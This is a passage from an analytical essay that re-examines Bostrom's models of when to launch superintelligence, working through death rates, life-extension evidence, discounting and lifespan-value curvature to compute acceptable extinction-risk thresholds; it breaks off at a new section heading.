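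Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or, better still, in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for people alive today. He thinks there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing cryonics methods already preserve people well enough, and have for decades, but hardly anyone signs up. He called the social obstacles formidable and noted that suspension also cuts people off from the lives they were part of. He thinks longevity medicine would attract more users, but expensive treatments would be hard to provide worldwide, and technical progress has been slow so far.

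Unlike longevity medicine, preservation could let someone who dies during a delay benefit from a successful launch later. If it works, waiting would do less harm. If 25% of the people who die could be revived after a launch, the effective death rate would fall from 0.76% to 0.57%, and at 10% safety progress the now-or-later threshold would fall from 6.1% to 4.5%. The benefit also depends on how many people use preservation, and at present levels of use it is close to zero. Preservation also does little for someone who wants superintelligence never to be built, unless another technology could revive people.

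Another commenter thought it absurd that launching immediately is better in the model at a 50% risk with 1% yearly progress, since preserved minds might be recoverable. Under the constant 2.5% death rate, waiting is better only if more than half of the people who die can be recovered. With the actual death rate, waiting is better at a 50% risk even if nobody can be recovered, because the threshold at 1% progress is 39%.

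### If the death rate changes before launch

Bostrom also tests sudden changes in mortality, using a more detailed model in which developers have a usable system and must decide how long to hold it back. Safety work goes very fast for the first few months of the pause, then slows down in stages. He discounts later years by 3% a year unless stated otherwise, and assumes that life after a success is twice as good as life now. The table shows the best pause lengths under this model for a system available today.

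| Risk when the pause begins | Deaths stay at 2.5% a year | Deaths double to 5% | Deaths drop to 0.07% | Deaths drop to 0.07%, discount rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
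| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

At a death rate of 0.07% a year, people would already have the 1,400-year life expectancy that a successful launch is supposed to bring. Bostrom describes the resulting pauses, at the 3% discount rate, as longer "but not dramatically so". That is fair for many of his scenarios. For example, when the system is ten years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, the best pause at high risk grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. But the description is less accurate when a dangerous system exists today, because the pause then grows from about six years to as many as 26.

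He gives two reasons why the pauses don't grow more. Most of the safety gains come early in the pause, and discounting makes people impatient even when nobody is dying. At a 3% discount rate and 2.5% mortality, waiting a year reduces the value of a later success by about 5.5%. Removing nearly all deaths lowers that to about 3.1%, a drop of less than half. The last column combines lower mortality with a lower discount rate. He gives no results for the lower discount rate with mortality unchanged, so readers can't tell how much of the extra waiting comes from longer lives.

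He notes that even if people stopped dying altogether, launching could still be best after a delay that is not extremely long. This requires that life after launch would be significantly better, that people discount the future to some degree, and that safety keeps improving.

### Dangers that arrive before superintelligence

Mortality might also rise. Bostrom lists several dangers that systems just short of superintelligence could create, including new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones, damage to political institutions and a major war between rival powers. He thinks that if mortality changes dramatically around that time, it is more likely to rise than fall, which he takes as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist. In reply to commenters, he added nuclear war, engineered pandemics and a breakdown of order. A collapse that humanity eventually recovers from could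 still kill a large share of the people alive now, so for a presentist it can be almost as bad as extinction.

Each such disaster raises h by its yearly chance multiplied by the share of people it would kill. A 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity adds 0.1 percentage points, which raises the now-or-later threshold from 6.1% to about 6.9% at 10% safety progress. Doubling actual deaths to about 126 million a year would raise the threshold to 12%.

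The doubling of the death rate in Bostrom's table, from 2.5% to 5%, would add about 208 million deaths a year in today's population, roughly 40 times the excess deaths in 2020. Even this extreme increase shortens his best pauses only modestly, which suggests that smaller dangers would shorten them very little.

Whether these dangers count against waiting depends on what people do while they wait. If near-superintelligent systems stay in wide use, the extra deaths count against waiting. If people also restrict the systems that could design weapons or direct drones, they prevent some of those deaths. For a danger to be a reason to launch sooner, a launch must also be able to remove it. If a successful superintelligence could not stop a nuclear war, the risk of one would raise the death rate both before and after launch, and people would have less reason to hurry.

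Bostrom accepts that presentist reasoning would also favour a "much slower and more risk-averse pace of AI development" if people could become safe both individually and collectively. He hopes that AI short of full superintelligence might speed up longevity research, and sees this as a further reason to place any pause as late as possible. A pause early enough to hold back that research could keep the ordinary death rate higher than it needs to be.

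## Set the size and likelihood of the benefit

In Bostrom's main case, a successful launch gives everyone alive an average of 1,400 more years of life, with the benefit starting immediately. The real gain could be much smaller or arrive decades later, and a launch that harms nobody might still not extend anyone's life. Some of these possibilities hardly change how much risk is worth taking, while others remove most of the case for a launch.

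### A 20-year-old's death rate for life

In developed countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine would lower everyone's annual death rate to about 0.07% and keep it there. Life expectancy would then be 1 divided by 0.0007, or about 1,430 years, which he rounds to 1,400. Rates of 0.05% and 0.08% would give 2,000 and 1,250 years.

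These are averages, and with a constant death rate, individual lifespans would vary widely. With an average of 1,400 years, 7% of people would die within the first century and half within 970 years, while about 3% would live for more than 5,000.

The philosophers Gustafsson and Kosonen make the same kind of estimate in *Prudential Longtermism*, using a slightly older group. Of Americans aged 30 in 2019, 0.13% died within the year. At that rate, a person would live about 770 years on average and have a 27% chance of living for 1,000. The average is little more than half of Bostrom's figure, but using it lowers the now-or-never threshold only from 97% to 95%.

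Bostrom calls his own figure conservative, because superintelligence could also reduce deaths from infections, accidents and suicidal depression. He also leaves out more radical possibilities, such as copying a mind into a computer and keeping backups. But Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that such an estimate also omits rare events such as wars and global catastrophes. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction within the next 100 years. If the danger stayed that high in every century after a successful launch, people would have about 390 years left on average, and the threshold would be 90%. This is a pessimistic assumption, since Ord's estimate includes the danger from AI itself.

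When a commenter called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy rises even at quite high levels of AI risk. Any figure in the high hundreds would illustrate this, but every such figure depends on the assumption that medicine can stop people from ageing.

### Curing diseases without stopping ageing

A successful launch might instead lead to cures for major diseases while people went on ageing as they do now. The gain would be far smaller, because the yearly risk of death in adults doubles roughly every eight years of age. If cures prevented half of all deaths at every age, a person of 68 would face the risk that a person of 60 faces today, so people would gain at most eight years of life.

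By the same reasoning, curing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age would add about three years. Worldwide, cancer causes about a sixth of deaths, and heart disease and stroke together cause about a third. The gain is small because most of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else. Three extra years on top of 40 would justify a now-or-never risk of only 7%.

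The table shows the thresholds for a range of benefits, assuming Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% before launch. The last column also assumes that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| What a success brings | Average years left | Now or never | Now or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cure for one major disease | 43 | 7% | 1.3% |
| Twenty extra years | 60 | 33% | 6.4% |
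| A doubled lifespan, to about 150 | 117 | 66% | 12.6% |
| The death rate of a 30-year-old American, for life | 770 | 95% | 18.2% |
| The death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for life | 1,400 | 97% | 18.6% |
| A million years | 1,000,000 | 99.996% | 19.2% |

Bostrom includes the case of 20 extra years to show what happens if medicine fails to address ageing, and he calls such assumptions about life extension "very modest". But if people kept ageing at the present pace, adding 20 years would require preventing more than 80% of deaths at every age. Curing a few major diseases would prevent far fewer, so 33% is too high for a launch that does not slow ageing. To add 1,360 years without slowing ageing, medicine would have to halve death rates about 170 times.

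Some people may not want a longer life. A commenter told Bostrom that humanity gives extreme longevity no priority, and asked whether any version of the model could give life extension a value of zero. The version with quality weights can. If people count only 40 years whatever happens, the now-or-never threshold is 1 − q0/q1, which is 50% if success makes life twice as good and zero if life stays the same. For these people, the case for a launch depends entirely on how much better life would become, for example through higher incomes.

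### Evidence about the limits of lifespan

A 2024 study in *Nature Aging*, led by S. Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois-Chicago, examined the eight longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that improvements in life expectancy had slowed since 1990. The study concludes that no more than 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 (quoted in Farrelly 2024, *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*). At the death rate Bostrom assumes after a success, 93% of people would live for another century.

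In ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says*, Olshansky said, "We have to recognize there's a limit." Mark Hayward of the University of Texas, who had no part in the work, thought it added something useful to research on mortality. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), William Mair, a professor of molecular metabolism, noted that average life expectancy in the countries studied rose between 1990 and 2019 but maximum lifespan did not change.

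We would expect this if medicine has been curing diseases without slowing ageing. The study is good evidence for the small gains in the top row of the table, but much weaker evidence about a technology that reverses ageing. It calls radical life extension implausible in this century unless medicine can markedly slow the biological processes of ageing, which Bostrom assumes superintelligence would do.

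Optimists think past trends are a poor guide to treatments aimed at ageing itself. *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*, published by Fight Aging!, a site that advocates such research, argues that an industry working on the causes of ageing should achieve much more than one that treated only its symptoms. That is plausible, but "much more" could mean 20 years instead of three, which is still far below 1,400.

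Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a more specific prediction in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay that Bostrom cites. Amodei expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and he thinks this could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. With that lifespan, the now-or-never threshold would be about 66%. Amodei is a leading optimist, but his figure for the years soon after powerful AI arrives would still give people less than a tenth of the remaining life they have in Bostrom's main case. People who lived to 150 might also benefit from later advances, but that is a further assumption.

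Human trials may also show that anti-ageing treatment does little for people who are already adults. Gustafsson and Kosonen report that anti-ageing research has made significant progress in animals and may soon move to human trials. They also cite a warning by the researcher Eileen Crimmins that treatment may have to begin at a very young age. In that case, it might come too late for most people alive today. Those who died during a delay would mostly have been too old for the treatment to help, so waiting would do much less harm on a presentist view.

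### The chance that a safe launch brings no long life

None of this evidence gives a probability that superintelligence would defeat ageing, and the 97% figure is based on the assumption that it would. To include that uncertainty, let q be the chance that a safe launch brings 1,400 years of life, and suppose that people otherwise live the 40 years they would have had anyway. After a safe launch, people then live an average of q × 1,400 + (1 − q) × 40 years. The table compares the thresholds for different values of q, again with safety progress of 10% a year.

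| Chance of 1,400 years after a safe launch | Average years left | Now or never | Now or later, 2.5% deaths a year | Now or later, 0.76% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 | 97% | 18.6% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 720 | 94% | 18.1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 176 | 77% | 14.8% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 54 | 25% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 3.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

A 10% chance that superintelligence would stop ageing is enough to justify a now-or-never extinction risk of 77%. Even at 1%, which Bostrom in 2003 thought was about the lowest reasonable estimate for life-extending medicine arriving in time, the threshold is 25%. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly fail to stop ageing could therefore still accept a one-in-four chance of extinction, because nearly all of the expected gain comes from the small chance that it succeeds.

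An even smaller chance can have the same effect if the lifespan is long enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of living for a million years adds about 1,000 years to the average and gives a threshold of 96%. Living that long would require a yearly risk of death of about one in a million. Gustafsson and Kosonen don't think anti-ageing treatment alone would achieve this, and they look to brain uploading for benefits on such a scale. A now-or-never result based on very small chances of very long lives therefore depends mostly on how large those chances are, and nobody has good evidence about that.

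Limited access to treatment has the same effect on the average as a low probability. One commenter asked Bostrom to consider a world in which only about 3,000 billionaires live for 1,400 years. Average remaining life would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the highest acceptable risk would be about one in 80,000. If a tenth of the population received treatment, the formula would again give 77%. The average doesn't show that the other nine-tenths would face that risk and gain nothing.

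The benefit and the risk also have to come from the same technology. An AI system that could only speed up the search for cancer drugs would probably be less able to kill everyone than one that could work out how to reverse ageing. It would be a mistake to combine the lower risk of the weaker system with the 1,400 years attributed to the stronger one. Another commenter argued that people could get very large benefits from AI without the autonomy and generality of superintelligence. If so, only the additional benefit of superintelligence can justify its additional risk.

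### Treatment that arrives after a delay

Bostrom expects treatments developed with weaker AI to reach patients slowly, but his models include no such delay for superintelligence, and death rates drop to 0.07% on the day it is launched.

Some of that lag could be short. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs have weak effects that are hard to detect, so a very effective treatment could get through them faster. A simple calculation supports this for real rejuvenation. In a rich country, roughly 200 of every 10,000 people aged 70 die within a year. If a treatment gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, only seven would die, and a large trial would show the difference in its first year. It would take much longer to learn whether the effect lasted, and longer still to treat eight billion people.

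A lag makes little difference to the now-or-never comparison. With the rising death rate used earlier, a treatment that arrived 30 years after launch would reach 66% of people alive today. They would have so much to gain that the threshold would fall only from 97% to 96%.

The comparison with waiting changes more because, perhaps surprisingly, a lag between launch and treatment increases the number of lives lost to a year's delay. If treatment always takes the same time after launch, launching a year later delays treatment by a year, and the people who miss out are those who die during that extra year. With no lag, they are the 0.76% of people now alive who die this year. A 30-year lag raises that share to about 1.5%, because the extra year comes when today's population is much older.

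| Time from launch to treatment | Share of today's people who miss treatment through a one-year delay | Now-or-later threshold at 10% progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 6.1% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| 30 years | 1.5% | 17% |

These higher thresholds depend on medical work starting only at launch. If researchers could use weaker AI systems to develop and test treatments during the delay, waiting would not postpone the treatments, and most of those deaths would no longer be a reason not to wait.

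### Outcomes worse than death

So far, a failed launch has meant that everyone dies, which the model values at zero. A commenter objected to Bostrom that AI could instead lead to outcomes much worse than death, such as large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. The commenter thought such outcomes were typical of near-misses, where developers almost succeed in aligning an AI, and especially of cases where powerful people align it to themselves.

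Suppose one failure in ten leaves people alive for 1,400 years in conditions so bad that each year cancels out ten good ones. The loss in that outcome is equivalent to 14,000 good years. Since the other nine failures count as zero, the average failure is a loss of 1,400 years, as far below zero as a success is above it. A launch today then beats never launching only if

(1 − p) × 1,400 − p × 1,400 > 40

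which holds when p, now the chance of either kind of failure, is below 48.6%. That is half the original threshold. The now-or-later threshold at 10% progress also halves, from 18.6% to 9.3% under Bostrom's death rate and from 6.1% to about 3% under the actual one. If only one failure in a hundred were this bad, the now-or-never threshold would still be 88%.

The result is much more severe if the terrible outcome can follow a technically successful launch. In the commenter's example, the AI works as intended but serves a few people who dominate everyone else. If more than 9% of technically successful launches ended in 1,400 years of such misery, launching would be worse than never launching, even with no risk of extinction. The AI would already be doing what its owners wanted, so waiting for better technical safety would not help, and people would need limits on who controls it instead.

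Commenters disagreed about how likely this is. One said that the economic reason for servitude disappears once machines are better than people at everything, and that most rich people are selfish rather than sadistic. Others replied that some powerful people enjoy dominance for its own sake, and that only a few of them would be enough. Commenters also disagreed about whether Bostrom's paper should cover the possibility. One thought he was excluding it along with other outlandish considerations, and another answered that fates worse than death already happen every day.

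The second commenter has the better argument. Technology that can restore an 85-year-old to youth and keep her alive for centuries could do the same to a prisoner. There is no clear reason to model the good use and leave out the bad one, although nobody knows what probability to give the bad one. Even a small probability matters, just as a small chance of a very long life does.

### Why a larger benefit stops mattering

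When people can wait, the highest acceptable risk levels off at m0/(m0 + r) as the benefit grows, as the comparison of launch dates showed. The algebra for one year of waiting is short. Let C be the value of reaching life after a success, so large that a year of ordinary life hardly counts beside it. The loss from deaths during the year, on the left, equals the gain from safety work, on the right, when

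m0 × (1 − p) × C = r × p × C

C appears on both sides, so a larger benefit leaves the balance unchanged. If benefits also count for less the later they come, at a discount rate of ρ a year, each year of waiting costs m0 + ρ instead of m0. The limit is then the one that Bostrom derives:

(m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r)

With no discounting and safety progress of 10% a year, using the actual death rate lowers the threshold's limit from 19.2% to 6.7%. The threshold reaches nine-tenths of its limit at a life expectancy of 400 years.

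A commenter missed this when he told Bostrom that a lifespan of a million or a billion years would have made immediate launch the model's best option in all but extreme cases. Bostrom replied that this isn't true of his later models, which include discounting and diminishing returns to long lives. It isn't true of his simplest timing model either. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, replacing a 1,400-year lifespan with an infinite one shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 9.1.

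Gustafsson and Kosonen call a person's situation one of "prudential longtermism" if her choices affect her own expected well-being mainly through their effects in the far future, which they take to begin in 100 years. They calculate that for a 30-year-old American who would otherwise live another 50 years, most of her expected years lie beyond that point if the chance of successful anti-ageing treatment is above 8%. With Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, the threshold is about 3%.

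Such a person may still prefer to delay superintelligence, because a launch could also deprive her of those distant years. People with a one-in-a-thousand chance of living a million years would accept an extinction risk of up to 96% if the choice were now or never. But if they can wait, then with actual death rates and safety progress of 10% a year, launching today is better for them only if the risk is below about 6.4%.

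## Choose how to value later years and very long lives

The thresholds so far count every year equally, so a 1,400-year life is worth 35 times as much as a 40-year one. Many people value later years of their own lives less, perhaps because those years are far off or because they would extend an already very long life. When Bostrom allows for these attitudes, the now-or-never threshold drops from 97% to as little as 44%. Nearly all of that drop comes from a discount rate he does not defend.

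### Death, impatience and the thousandth year

Bostrom keeps mortality out of his discount rate because the death rate already covers the chance of dying. If a 30-year-old also discounted a year of her life a century from now because she might die first, she would count the same risk twice.

She might also care less about the year merely because it is far away. Economists call this pure time preference and measure it with a discount rate, ρ. A year of life t years away counts for e^(−ρt) of a year today. At 3%, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, a year of life 40 years away counts for 30% of a year today, and one a century away counts for 5%.

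Extra years might also be worth less to her if she already has a great many, whatever the date. Bostrom gives a life of x further years the value

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where γ is the curvature over lifespan. If γ is zero, every year counts equally. At his medium value of 0.26, ten extra years are worth about 2.6 times as much to someone who would otherwise live 30 years as to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Over long periods, this is a much gentler adjustment than a 3% discount rate.

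### From 97% to 61%

Discounting adds the discount rate ρ to both death rates. With ρ = 0.03, the 40 years that people expect without a launch shrink to 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 discounted years, and the 1,400 years after a success shrink to 32.6. The longer life is worth only 1.8 times as much as the shorter one, because its first century holds 95% of its discounted value. Even an endless life would be worth 33.3 discounted years. The now-or-never threshold is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%.

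If life after a success is also twice as good, its value doubles to 65.1 and the threshold rises to 72%. Curvature then brings it down to 61%. The full formula is

p < 1 − [q0(m1 + ρ)/(q1(m0 + ρ))]^(1−γ)

The table follows Bostrom's order and adds his best waiting times for the running example, in which a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Now or never | Best wait from 50% risk | Risk at launch |
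|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Discount rate of 3% | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after a success twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Curvature of 0.26 | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting cuts the now-or-never threshold by more than half but lengthens the best wait by only two years. Curvature matters much less. With no discounting or gain in quality, a curvature of 0.26 lowers the threshold only from 97% to 93%.

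When safety progress is slow, discounting can make the best wait extremely long. At 0.1% progress a year and equal quality, Bostrom gives a wait of 142 years for a risk of 50% and 825 years for a risk of 99%. Under his constant death rate, about nine of today's 8.3 billion people would still be alive after 825 years, so waiting that long is in practice the same as waiting forever.

Bostrom concludes that discounting "rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high". That is fair if safety improves by 10% a year or more. But if it improves by 1% a year, his medium discount rate changes an immediate launch to a 29-year wait when the risk is 50%, and lengthens a 14-year wait to 76 years when the risk is 80%.

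### When impatience brings the launch forward

If a success would make life longer but no better, discounting always delays the launch. Waiting a year gives people one more year of ordinary life and makes the long life start a year later. At a 3% discount rate, the later start loses people 3% of 32.6 years, or 0.98 years, which almost cancels the gain. But the ordinary year is certain, while the long life depends on the launch succeeding, so impatient people do slightly better by waiting.

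If life after a success is twice as good, people lose 3% of 65.1 years, or almost two years, by starting it later, and still gain only one ordinary year. Discounting is now a reason to launch earlier. Without discounting, survivors would lose nothing by starting later, because the better life would last just as long whenever it began.

Bostrom writes that this reversal happens when the gap in quality is "sufficiently large". It also depends on how fast safety improves. From his formula for the best launch date, a higher discount rate brings the launch forward when

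r × (q1/q0 − 1) > m0 − m1

With doubled quality and a death rate of 2.5%, a higher discount rate shortens the best wait only if safety progress exceeds 2.4% a year. In his tables, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7 when a risk of 50% falls by 10% a year, but lengthens it from 21.9 years to 31.4 when a risk of 80% falls by only 1% a year. In the now-or-never comparison, where there is no safety progress, discounting always lowers the tolerable risk.

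### The now-or-later test again

With h for the share of people who currently die each year, the now-or-later threshold becomes

p = [h + ρ − (m1 + ρ) × q0/q1]/(h + ρ + r)

The table uses the actual death rate of 0.76% and safety progress of 10% a year.

| Discount rate | Same quality | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| 1.5% | 5.4% | 11.5% | 16.4% |
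| 3% | 4.8% | 15.6% | 24.2% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 19.8% | 32.2% |

Without discounting, a better life still hardly changes the acceptable risk, but at a 3% discount rate, doubling the quality of life raises it from about 5% to about 16%.

Most of that increase comes from having to wait for a better life, rather than from deaths during the wait. If quality of life doubles and the discount rate is 3%, a year's delay loses about 0.95 discounted years because the better life starts later, after subtracting the ordinary year people gain by waiting, and about 0.5 because some people die first. Both losses apply only if the launch would have succeeded. Even if nobody died during the wait, the threshold would be about 11%. The main reason to hurry in this case is that people want a better life soon, so the comparison with a dying heart patient no longer fits the argument well.

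The best wait changes in the same way. In the running example, with the climbing death rate used earlier, it is 14.9 years without discounting. A 3% discount rate lengthens it to 16.4 years, and doubling the quality of life then shortens it to about 10 years.

The doubling of quality of life is an assumption, and better health alone probably could not produce it. Health economists usually give full health a weight of 1, so restoring it would double quality of life only for someone whose current weight is 0.5. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. Even in this group, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, which implies a weight of at least 11/12. If a success raised quality only from 11/12 to 1, the threshold at a 3% discount rate would be 6.6%. A doubling would have to come mostly from wealth, new abilities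 or other improvements that such surveys don't measure.

### Where the curvature figure comes from

Bostrom takes his values of γ from studies of how people trade years of life against health or risk. Those studies typically fit a curve in which the value of t years is proportional to t raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. γ is 1 minus that power, so he uses 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35 as low, medium and high values. If the other assumptions behind the 61% figure stay the same, the threshold is 66% with the low value and 56% with the high value.

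Among other studies, Bostrom cites *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models* by Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, which reports two surveys in Spain. In the first, 977 people imagined living for ten years in various states of health and then dying. For each state that seemed better than death, they said how many years in full health would be just as good. In the second, another 300 people answered similar questions about lives that combined those states with periods of full health. The researchers used the first group's answers to predict the second group's, and a curve with a power of 0.65 predicted them much better than counting every year equally. That power corresponds to Bostrom's high value of γ, not his medium one.

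The other study used a design that still works if people misjudge probabilities. Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005), in *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility*, asked people to choose between two treatments without knowing which of two diseases they had. One treatment gave 55 years of life if they had the first disease and none if they had the second. The other gave 45 years if they had the first disease, and people said how many years it would have to give for the second to make the treatments equally good.

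Suppose someone answers six years. The researchers then change the zero in the first treatment to six and ask again. If the new answer is 14, the eight years from six to 14 are worth as much to this person as the first six, because each gain makes up for the same ten-year loss. Later years therefore count for less to this person than earlier ones. Bleichrodt and Pinto's two experiments showed this pattern.

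Simpler questions can't separate curvature from a dislike of gambling. Bleichrodt and Pinto describe an earlier study of men with testicular cancer. The median patient was indifferent between four more years for certain and an even chance of ten years or immediate death. If he treated the odds correctly, his answer implies a γ of about 0.24, very close to Bostrom's medium value. But his answer would also fit a γ of zero if he treated a 50% chance as 40%.

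The way people are asked can change the results considerably. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt et al., 2007) cites a study in which procedures that should in theory have agreed gave values from 0.48 to 0.80 for a single health state. The blog Healthcare Economist's summary puts the power for length of life at about 0.75. Agreement on a figure near 0.74 is reassuring for ordinary medical decisions, but people made these choices about ordinary lifespans, not very long ones.

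### Stretching the curve to centuries

The Spanish survey covered ten-year periods, and the longest fixed period in Bleichrodt and Pinto's questions was 55 years. A life of 1,400 years is about 25 times as long, and the surveys give no evidence about choices involving lives that long. Extending the curve that far requires assuming that people make the same proportional trade-offs at every length of life. Under that assumption, the cancer patient who would accept four years in place of an even chance at ten would also accept 560 years in place of an even chance at 1,400. Attema and Brouwer (2010), in *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO*, report that the evidence for constant proportions is mixed.

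Combining curvature with discounting may also count impatience twice. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues note that the power can reflect attitudes to risk, time preference and the falling value of extra years. Bostrom discounts future years at 3%, then applies the curve to the discounted total. If the people in those surveys already gave later years less weight, his calculation reduces the value of those years twice.

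The shape of the curve also matters, because two curves that agree reasonably well at one length of life can differ a great deal at another. As a check, Bostrom tries an exponential curve, set to match the medium case at about 65 discounted years. With his other assumptions unchanged, it gives a now-or-never threshold of 69%, compared with 61% for the power curve. If the same two curves are applied to 40 and 1,400 undiscounted years of equal quality, the exponential curve instead gives the lower threshold, 85% compared with 93%.

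Readers can also estimate their own γ by asking how large a risk of immediate death they would accept to double their remaining years. A γ of 0.26 implies that they would accept up to 40%. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a 50% risk, and many would surely refuse 40% too. Someone who would accept at most 10% has a γ of about 0.85. Without discounting, she would accept a risk of up to 42% to have 1,400 years left instead of 40. If she would accept at most 1% to double her remaining years, that limit falls to about 5%. Some people may refuse such gambles for reasons unrelated to length of life, such as having children to look after. Even so, their answers concern a risk of immediate death, which the Spanish survey did not test, and suggest that 0.26 may be too low for many people.

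### Applying the curve to the wrong number

Curvature describes how a person values her own life, so the calculation should apply the curve to each lifespan she might have and then average the results. Bostrom averages the lifespans first. Correcting this raises the threshold in his main case only from 61% to about 62%.

The order of averaging and applying the curve matters more when a long life is unlikely. In the earlier case, a safe launch gives a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of 40. Without discounting, applying the curve to the average of 176 years gives a now-or-never threshold of 67%, while applying it to the two outcomes separately gives 56%. The second threshold is lower because most of the average comes from a small chance of very many years, and the curve gives those years less weight. Anyone who includes doubts about anti-ageing medicine should therefore apply the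 curve before averaging.

A larger problem arises when γ is 1 or more, because u(x) then falls without limit as x approaches zero. (At exactly 1, u(x) is the logarithm of x.) Immediate death leaves no further years, so its value is negative infinity. Even a one-in-a-trillion risk of it then makes launching today infinitely bad, and the same reasoning would rule out crossing a road. This result comes from the formula and isn't evidence of how cautious people are. Modelers can easily produce it by accident, because economists often use values above 1 for curvature over consumption, which is a different quantity.

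The problem arises because the count of years starts from zero today, as if nobody had lived any yet. A milder form of it affects Bostrom's results. With a γ of 0.26, the first few days of further life have an enormous value per day, so his table includes best waits of three or four days. With a risk of 50% and no safety progress, waiting doesn't make the launch any safer, and Bostrom's table lists an immediate launch as best. But his formula gives a best wait of about 1.7 years.

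One possible repair is to count the years that people have already lived. A 30-year-old then has a total life of 30 years if the launch kills her today, 70 years without a launch and 1,430 years if the launch succeeds. Without discounting, the now-or-never threshold is 95% at a γ of 0.26, 78% at 1 and 42% at 2. The acceptable risk now falls gradually as γ rises instead of dropping suddenly to zero, although the formula still fails for a newborn.

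### Whether to discount within one life

One argument for discounting later years is that people are impatient, and a calculation meant to reflect what people alive today want arguably has to include their impatience. Another is that a person might change a great deal over several centuries. A woman of 30 might share few memories, friendships or aims with herself at 830, so she could reasonably care less about that future self than about herself next year.

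But the date alone doesn't make a year of life better or worse for the person living it. At a 3% discount rate, one healthy year now is worth as much as 20 healthy years a century from now, or more than ten trillion a millennium from now. Few people would defend those trade-offs on reflection. The argument that people change over time doesn't support a fixed rate either, because some people would change much less than others.

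Interest rates are poor evidence for pure time preference, since they also reflect the chance of dying and the expectation of being richer later. A 1997 study by Bleichrodt and Johannesson, cited by Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues, tested several ways of predicting how people rank different courses of health over time. Undiscounted time trade-off answers predicted the rankings best. The study did not cover periods of centuries, but it gives no support to a 3% rate.

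People's impatience may not be constant either. Bostrom describes a swimmer who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain the hesitation. People who approached the launch in this way might postpone it each time the date arrived. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about such postponement if a single actor or an international body controls the timing.

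A discount rate of zero is the more defensible starting point for a calculation about how well people's lives go, and a rate of 3% can test how much impatience would change the answer. When people can wait, the choice of rate matters a great deal if life after a success would be much better, but very little if it would only be longer.

### The view that seventy years are enough

Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living far beyond it adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. He distinguishes it from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which gives priority to people who would otherwise miss out on a normal lifespan. If living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would presumably lengthen to match, whereas the full cup view would still hold that years far beyond 70 add little.

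Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years before she turns 70, and a successful launch would raise that to about 39.4. If years after 70 count for nothing and life gets no better, the now-or-never threshold is 6%. If life instead becomes twice as good, the threshold is 53%. Bostrom accepts that the best launch dates would be significantly later on this view, partly because young people would be risking the years that count most.

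The view has to be quite extreme to have this effect. If, without a launch, she can also expect ten years after 70, and each year beyond 70 counts a tenth as much as an earlier one, the threshold is 78% even with no gain in quality. The threshold falls to 30% if each later year counts a hundredth as much.

In reply, Bostrom argues that the view confuses age with the problems that usually come with it. Old people today often face pain, loneliness and failing abilities, so extra years may seem less attractive. Those reasons would not apply to someone healthy at 90, with friends who also expected to live for centuries. He adds that old people tend to place a high value on living longer. The hospital patients aged 80 and over were reluctant to give up time for better health, and those still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

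This is a good reply to anyone who draws a line at 70. But the patients were thinking about months or a few years, so it doesn't show that the nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as the fiftieth. A person might stay healthy and still run out of things she wants to do. Someone with that worry would probably expect this to take a few centuries, though, and 300 good years in place of 40 would still give a now-or-never threshold of 87%.

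## Add income and the cost of safety

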